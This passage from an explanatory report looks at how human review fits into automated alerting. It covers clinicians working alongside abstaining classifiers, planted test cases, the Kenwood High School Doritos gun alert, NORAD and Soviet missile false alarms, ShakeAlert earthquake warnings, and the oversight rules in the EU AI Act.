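| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra overtreatment but did not reduce the extra undertreatment. A miss is the worse error in a warning system, so for that use, abstaining was no safer than showing predictions that were mostly wrong.

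Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians either took the abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition or were drawn to other diagnoses by the predictions still on display. Before the assisted cases began, clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the model might or might not rate the condition as likely, but this evidently did not prevent the misses.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase from 31%. Tiredness cannot explain why undertreatment was as high with withheld predictions as with wrong ones, because clinicians were randomly assigned to these groups. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and two points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and had more men and more doctors, rather than physician assistants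 and nurse practitioners.

A single yes-or-no warning is more like the Serengeti task than the respiratory one. But a hospital screen that shows several risks and leaves one blank could mislead a nurse in the way Jabbour and colleagues describe. The abstention message should at least state that the patient still needs an assessment, and the hospital should count misses when it tests the wording.

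### A harder queue

Referral also changes which cases people see. In the Serengeti project, individual volunteers were right about 96% of photographs. The model abstained on about 1% of photographs, and on a sample of these the participants in the experiment were right only 58% of the time without any information about the model. Part of that drop is because the participants were different people from the volunteers, and the researchers chose a sample on which the model was wrong half the time. But the photographs were also harder, as the model's own accuracy was 97.8% on those it answered and 57.7% on those it would have referred.

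People and models also tend to fail on the same cases. When participants did not see the model's guess, they were right about 66.3% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. A hospital that measures its reviewers on all patients will therefore overestimate how well they judge the cases in its review band. Suppose they would recognize 95% of the 60 events that score above the band, 60% of the 30 events in it and 20% of the ten below it. From their overall sensitivity of 77%, the hospital would expect them to miss seven of the 30 events in the band, but they would miss 12.

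Referral also changes the mix of cases people see. Animals appeared in about 30% of all the photographs and 46% of the referred ones. At the hospital, referral raises the share of events from 0.1% to 0.6%. This should weaken the low-prevalence effect somewhat, but 0.6% is still below the 1% prevalence at which radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 30% of cancers.

Referral can still be worthwhile when reviewers are worse on hard cases than on easy ones, because they only have to improve on what would happen if nobody examined the band. Reviewing the 5,000 patients costs 5,000, and wrongly confirming 1% of the non-events adds about 1,000. If a miss costs 1,000, the reviews at least break even when reviewers find six or more of the 30 events. Real reviewers can also order a blood test or go back to the patient an hour later, which the people in these experiments could not do.

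### Planted test cases

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at did not reduce it. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but this produces a candidate in every image. When researchers then asked whether the candidate was a real target, the effect returned.

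Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found a larger share of the ordinary targets when the researchers added one planted display with a T for every five ordinary displays and showed them where the T was after they answered. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

In another experiment, students looked for two letters, and the planted displays contained either one or both. Students became no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked sooner at items that resembled the letter planted most often. They found 75.6% of ordinary targets with planted targets and 68.0% without, but did not inspect more items before giving up.

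Planted cases therefore have to resemble the real events, which limits their value for events that might take an unfamiliar form. They also take time to review, since planting one for every five referrals would add 1,000 records to the hospital's 5,000 referrals. A gain of 7.6 percentage points on 30 events is 2.3 more events found, which the hospital values at about 2,300 reviews. Subtracting the 1,000 planted reviews leaves a net benefit of about 1,300. A rise of 1.3 percentage points in false confirmations would cancel that benefit. Such a rise is possible, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased false alarms as well as detections.

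It is also unclear whether planting test cases is better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Measurement may be the stronger reason to plant cases. If reviewers miss 300 of 1,000 planted septic patients, the hospital knows their miss rate on such patients to within about three percentage points. With 30 real events, the uncertainty would be about 16 points either way. The planted cases would also provide the human decisions needed for learning to defer, made under normal working conditions. Airport scanners already add false images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. A hospital could do the same with old records, as long as it kept the planted patients' results from reaching the wards, as Evans and colleagues did.

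### Judging first, and judging fewer

Another remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the classifier's score. The Serengeti results support hiding the classifier's guess, but they do not show what happens if reviewers see it after making their own judgement. In the German breast-screening study, warnings that appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious helped find 204 cancers. This is encouraging, but the study did not compare this order with showing the warning first.

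A smaller experiment found no benefit from showing people the software's result after they had made their own judgement. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, reports that 20 operators who scanned the same five patients made the right biopsy recommendation 69.8% of the time before seeing the software's result and 69.2% afterwards. The review recommends recording the first judgement, the software's result and the final decision. A hospital with such records could count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the result. It could not count this if reviewers saw the score from the start.

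If reviewers have to see the classifier's answer, a warning about its reliability may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The traffic light also depends on the other models recognizing the error, and they may be as unsure as the classifier about the cases it refers to reviewers.

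The case for capping each reviewer's workload depends on how much more carefully people judge when they have fewer cases. Suppose the 2,500 highest-scoring patients in the hospital's band include 24 of its 30 events. If reviewers find 70% of events when checking all 5,000 patients, they find 21. They would find as many by checking only those 2,500 if the cap raised their sensitivity to 88%. Sensitivities of 70% and 88% match the radiologists' results in ordinary work and in the test session, but prevalence explains that gap better than workload does, and the cap would raise prevalence only from 0.6% to about 1%. A hospital could measure the effect of a cap by varying the number of referrals per shift and comparing how many planted cases the reviewers miss.

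## How is human verification built into alerting systems?

A reviewer's correct judgement is useful only if it reaches the people who act on alarms. Organizations therefore need rules for who checks an alert, who may respond to it and how to stop a response that has already begun.

### From detection to dispatch

In most alerting systems, software detects a possible event, and a person verifies it by looking at the evidence. Someone with the authority to act then chooses a response, and a dispatcher sends the police, a medical team or an order. If the alert proves false, somebody has to cancel the response.

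Omnilert, for example, sells software that searches images from a school's existing cameras for guns. The company's monitoring staff review detections above a set threshold before passing them to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school system's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*).

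Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the company's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, Matthews reports, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same period, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police.

Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they cannot recover an event the software missed, and every extra check may reject a real one. If the software detects 90% of visible guns and two successive reviewers each confirm 95% of the real ones they see, the police receive alerts for about 81% of visible guns.

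### How much time a review can take

A real event continues to do harm while a reviewer looks at it. Suppose each minute of delay costs d if the event is real and a review takes t minutes. As before, p is the probability of an event, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review. With a reviewer who makes no mistakes, a review is better than an immediate alarm if

R + p·d·t < (1 − p)F, which means t < [(1 − p)F − R] / (p·d)

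Suppose that sending armed police to a school by mistake is 500 times as bad as reviewing an alert, and that each minute of delay with a real gunman is 5,000 times as bad. It is then worth waiting up to about ten minutes for a review if the alert has a 1% chance of being real, but only six seconds if the chance is 50%.

A review that finishes too late for the warning to be useful is worse than doing nothing. Its expected loss is R + pM, where R is the loss from the review itself, p is the probability of a real event, and M is the loss from a miss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of only pM. When review would take too long, designers have to decide in advance which evidence will trigger an automatic alarm.

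| System | Time available | Effect of a false alarm | Where people fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake warning | Seconds | People take cover and trains slow down | They set the rules beforehand and withdraw false alerts afterwards |
| School gun detection | Seconds to minutes | Armed police may confront a student | They check the image before calling the police |
| Missile warning | Minutes, up to about half an hour | Possibly nuclear war | They check the sensors, assess the threat and decide on the response |
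| Sepsis alerts | Often hours | Unnecessary tests or antibiotics | A nurse or doctor examines the patient |

An organization can also begin a reversible response while the review continues. A school might lock its doors, or a dispatcher might send a patrol car. This makes waiting less dangerous, but only if a cancellation reaches everyone who is already responding.

### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

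On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was sitting outside with friends after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged the bag of Doritos he was holding as a possible gun. The school system gives the following timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
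| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, who called the local police precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrived |

According to the students' later lawsuit, eight officers, several with their guns drawn, arrived in at least six cars. The officers allegedly made Allen and three friends kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The complaint's times differ slightly from the official ones. *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the alert came at about 7:05 and police had surrounded the students by 7:21.

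The software may not have reacted to the bag alone. According to The Banner, the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none and noted that the software looks at objects without considering race or gender. But a program that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, for example if it handles dark skin or poor lighting badly. Ruling that out would require comparing false-alert rates between groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which a test of the software could not answer.

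### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The police arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police reported that they had cleared the school grounds.

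The information that could have stopped the response also didn't reach the officers. The first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which didn't mention the software or the reviewers who had rejected its alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

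School officials and Omnilert said the technology had worked as intended, according to an earlier report in The Banner. The reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes. But the school system had also sent the unverified alert to people who could call the police themselves, even after it was cancelled.

Even a very rare oversight becomes likely when a system sends many false alerts to many people. The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If 3,000 cancelled alerts each went to 15 people, there would be 45,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation and call for help. A mistake rate of 1 in 45,000 would produce one such incident on average.

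Alerting fewer people would reduce this risk, but a principal may be the person best placed to lock the doors or see what a student is holding. The school system could instead send the principal the alert only after safety staff have validated it. If reviewers took as long as they did at Kenwood, the principal could learn of a real gun up to two minutes later. Alternatively, the system could display the alert's current status on the image, so that a cancellation stays visible when the picture is enlarged.

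The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators were told that principals received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not confirm it because nobody supplied attendance records. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

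### What the students allege

The four students filed suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They accuse the police of unlawful searches and the company of negligence. Omnilert, the police and the school system have declined to comment, and no court has ruled on the claims.

The software allegedly gave a 90% probability that a gun was present in one case. Fewer than one in 100 of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police, even after the company's staff had removed most of the software's mistakes. If most of those alerts had scores near 90%, the scores were far too high. However, one alleged score is not enough to establish this, and some alerts that did not require the police involved replica weapons.

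The inspector general's figures do not quite support the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, because flagging a realistic toy gun is an understandable error and a school may well want to know about the toy. The figures do show that emergencies are rare enough among the alerts for the low-prevalence effect to be a concern.

The students also allege that Omnilert's own reviewers failed to recognize the bag and forwarded the image, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. If this is true, forwarding the image was not necessarily careless. When a miss is far worse than a second review, a first reviewer should pass on any image that might show a gun. The danger is that the next person treats a forwarded image as confirmed, which is a form of automation bias even though a person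 forwarded it.

The students want a court order that would bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training. The Lawyers' Committee recommends several specific changes:

- School officials should confirm that the evidence shows a firearm before they use an alert to summon police.
- The dispatch system should log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers should check an alert's status before sending officers.
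- Officers should know when a call originated from an AI alert.
- Nobody should override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree.

At Kenwood, the second change would have worked only if the person calling the precinct had identified the report as an Omnilert alert. The last would have required the principal to reach the safety staff first. It could also delay help if the reviewers had cancelled a real alert, so it should not apply to anyone who has seen the weapon directly.

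Emergency agencies can also fail to prepare for cancelling an alert sent to the public. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared a message for a false alarm.

### The gun the cameras missed

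On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system raised no alarm before the shooting. The district's spokesman said the shooter was too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

The company disputes that the software failed. In a statement published in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, it said the district had connected about a quarter of the school's cameras to the system, including one in the cafeteria, but that this camera pointed at a different part of the room. It also believed the shooter kept the gun hidden until the shooting. The same camera later raised an alert when police officers entered with their guns drawn, so the software could detect guns there under some conditions.

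If the software missed the gun because the shooter was too far away, it needs better pictures or greater sensitivity. If the camera pointed elsewhere, the school needs more connected cameras. Neither remedy would help while a gun is under a jacket. In all three cases the software sends nothing to the reviewers, so even excellent human verification cannot correct the miss. An unconnected camera has the same effect as a classifier that abstains without telling anyone and defaults to "no alarm".

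Camera coverage can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the software. If a gun were equally likely to appear in front of any camera in a school and only a quarter of the cameras were connected, the software could detect at most 25% of guns. With the 90% detection rate and the two reviewers in the earlier example, the police would learn of 20% of guns.

Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union counters in Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that most shooters reveal their weapon just before they use it, which leaves almost no chance of stopping the first shots. Fraser replied that the system at least gives the police the attacker's exact location. Faster help could save lives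 even after the shooting has begun, but Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, agreed that no data yet showed that gun-detection software prevents school shootings.

In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the Antioch High School shooting, sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports Henin's allegations that Omnilert's marketing promised too much and that Omnilert later added warnings about false alerts and the need for human verification. The district has since connected more cameras and installed a second detection system from another company.

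### Two kinds of sensor

Missile warning in the United States follows a rule, known as dual phenomenology, that calls for evidence from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground-based radars detect the missile itself later in its flight. Something that causes a false detection in one kind of sensor, such as a bright reflection, is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time.

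Waiting for the second confirmation, from radar, leaves leaders less time to respond, because the radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine may take 15 minutes or less.

Suppose each kind of sensor falsely indicates an attack in one hour out of 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will do so in the same hour only once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years. Requiring both to agree also means missing more attacks, since two sensors that each detect 95% of attacks would both detect only about 90%.

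The calculation changes if both kinds of data pass through the same computer. If that computer shows a false attack once in 10,000 hours, it will cause a false alarm about every 14 months, however good the sensors are. To discover such a fault, people have to bypass the computer and ask the sensor sites what they see. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults of this type.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

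On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape, but the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, simulated data entered the live warning system.

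Missile launch crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no attack. Six minutes after the alarm, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles either, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Officials were more sceptical of the warning from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

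The next false alarm came on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed 200 or 2,000 missiles.

During one false alarm, bomber crews started their engines and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. But command posts were showing different numbers at different times, which a real attack would not explain. The warning centres compared signals from several sources and established within minutes that the alarm was false, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*.

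The same fault produced almost identical warnings three days later, but the response was smaller. The internal White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews again started their engines, but the national emergency command aircraft did not move. The earlier alarm had probably made officials more doubtful. Such doubt, though helpful when the next alarm is false, is dangerous when it is real. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of a disturbing "complacency" about handling false alerts.

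GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, told a committee in 1985 that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had caused the false warnings. Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facilities cost more than $16 million. GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, had also criticized a computer upgrade that began in 1968 and was still unfinished. After the June alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

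On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said that the system had rated the reliability of its warning as "highest". He nevertheless reported a false alarm, because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground-based radars would have needed several more minutes to detect any missiles, and they never detected one. Investigators later concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

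Petrov relied on his view of how a country would be likely to start a nuclear war, which was not part of the satellite data. If a five-missile warning were 100 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack, it would be evidence against an attack, however confident the computer was. But this argument would have failed if the Americans had planned a small first strike to disable Soviet command posts. Relations between the two countries were also much worse than in 1979, so another officer might have reached a different conclusion from the same warning.

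### AI between the sensors and the president

The US military is now considering AI for missile warning. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine data from several sources and find connections analysts might miss. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones and detect faulty sensors.

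The last of these uses addresses a real cause of past alarms. A program that compared the displays at different command posts in June 1980 could have flagged the contradiction immediately. Comparing a signal with earlier launches is less reassuring, because the records contain tests and space launches but no nuclear attack. A match can help show that an object is a missile, but it provides little evidence of where the missile is going or why. Agahi similarly argues that an AI may detect a launch correctly yet lack the political and military context needed to judge the threat.

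Combining all the data in one model would also weaken the protection that independent sensors provide. If the same model interprets the satellite and radar data, one error in it can make both seem to show an attack, much as a single faulty chip did in 1980. Operators could limit this risk by also sending the data from each kind of sensor separately to a person who can read it without the model.

Governments have so far focused on the final decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. Neither commitment specifies how much of the analysis a program may do first. An officer with five minutes and only a model's summary is still in the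 loop, but has little chance of finding an error in the summary.

### Earthquakes leave no time for review

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, sends alerts without human review. It detects earthquakes that have already begun rather than predicting them. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves that travel at about 6 kilometres per second, followed by slower waves at about 3.5 kilometres per second that cause most of the damage. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves, and computers estimate the earthquake's location and size and send alerts ahead of the slower waves.

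Suppose it takes five seconds to detect an earthquake and another five to get the alert to people's phones. The table shows how much warning people would have at different distances from the source, with and without a ten-second check by a person.

| Distance | Slower waves arrive after | Automatic warning | Warning after a ten-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 seconds | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 seconds | 4 seconds | None |
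| 100 km | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 200 km | 57 seconds | 47 seconds | 37 seconds |

Having a seismologist check each earthquake alert would do the most harm where the shaking is strongest. People 200 kilometres away would have time to wait for the check, but only a very large earthquake would endanger them. Ten seconds is also an optimistic estimate of how long the check would take, since a seismologist would have to be at the screen at all hours and recognize the pattern immediately.

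ShakeAlert uses rules set in advance instead of a human reviewer. Its main detection method requires signals from several stations before it reports an earthquake. Government emergency alerts go to a phone only if the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0 and the system expects at least light shaking at the phone's location. MyShake, an optional phone app, has lower thresholds.

A false alert also does little harm. People get under a table for a minute, and trains may slow down. If missing an earthquake is 20 times as bad as taking cover for nothing, the cost rule favors an alert whenever the probability is above about 5%. That threshold would be too low for alerts that involve armed police at a school or bombers on a runway.

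The rules can still fail, as they did on 4 December 2025, when ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The Geological Survey later removed the event from its website, but by then people had already taken cover or ignored the warning. A cancellation in such a system comes too late to prevent the response, but it still lets people know that it is safe to carry on and allows train operators to resume normal speed.

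Frequent false alerts could still cause alarm fatigue. Seismologists can send fewer of them by requiring more stations or a higher estimated magnitude, but doing so delays alerts or misses some earthquakes. They have to make that trade-off beforehand, using records of past earthquakes and false detections.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

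- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

None of this requires a person to approve every output. An automatic alarm could comply if qualified people monitored it and could shut it off. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt some police, border, migration and asylum uses.

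Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A school system without attendance records for the training would have difficulty proving that it had trained them. But Article 14 does not specifically address whether a reversal reaches people already acting on an output. At Kenwood, the reviewers had the power to reverse the alert and did so within two minutes. A similar case in Europe would probably depend on the Act's more general duties, such as identifying and reducing foreseeable risks.

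The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that dispatches emergency services or prioritises their calls. It does not name gun detection, so a detector that only alerts school staff might fall outside the list, while one that sends police directly would be more likely to count. The Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, such as missile warning.

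The oversight duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. In 2026, the EU agreed amendments that delayed them until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which can include sepsis software, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.
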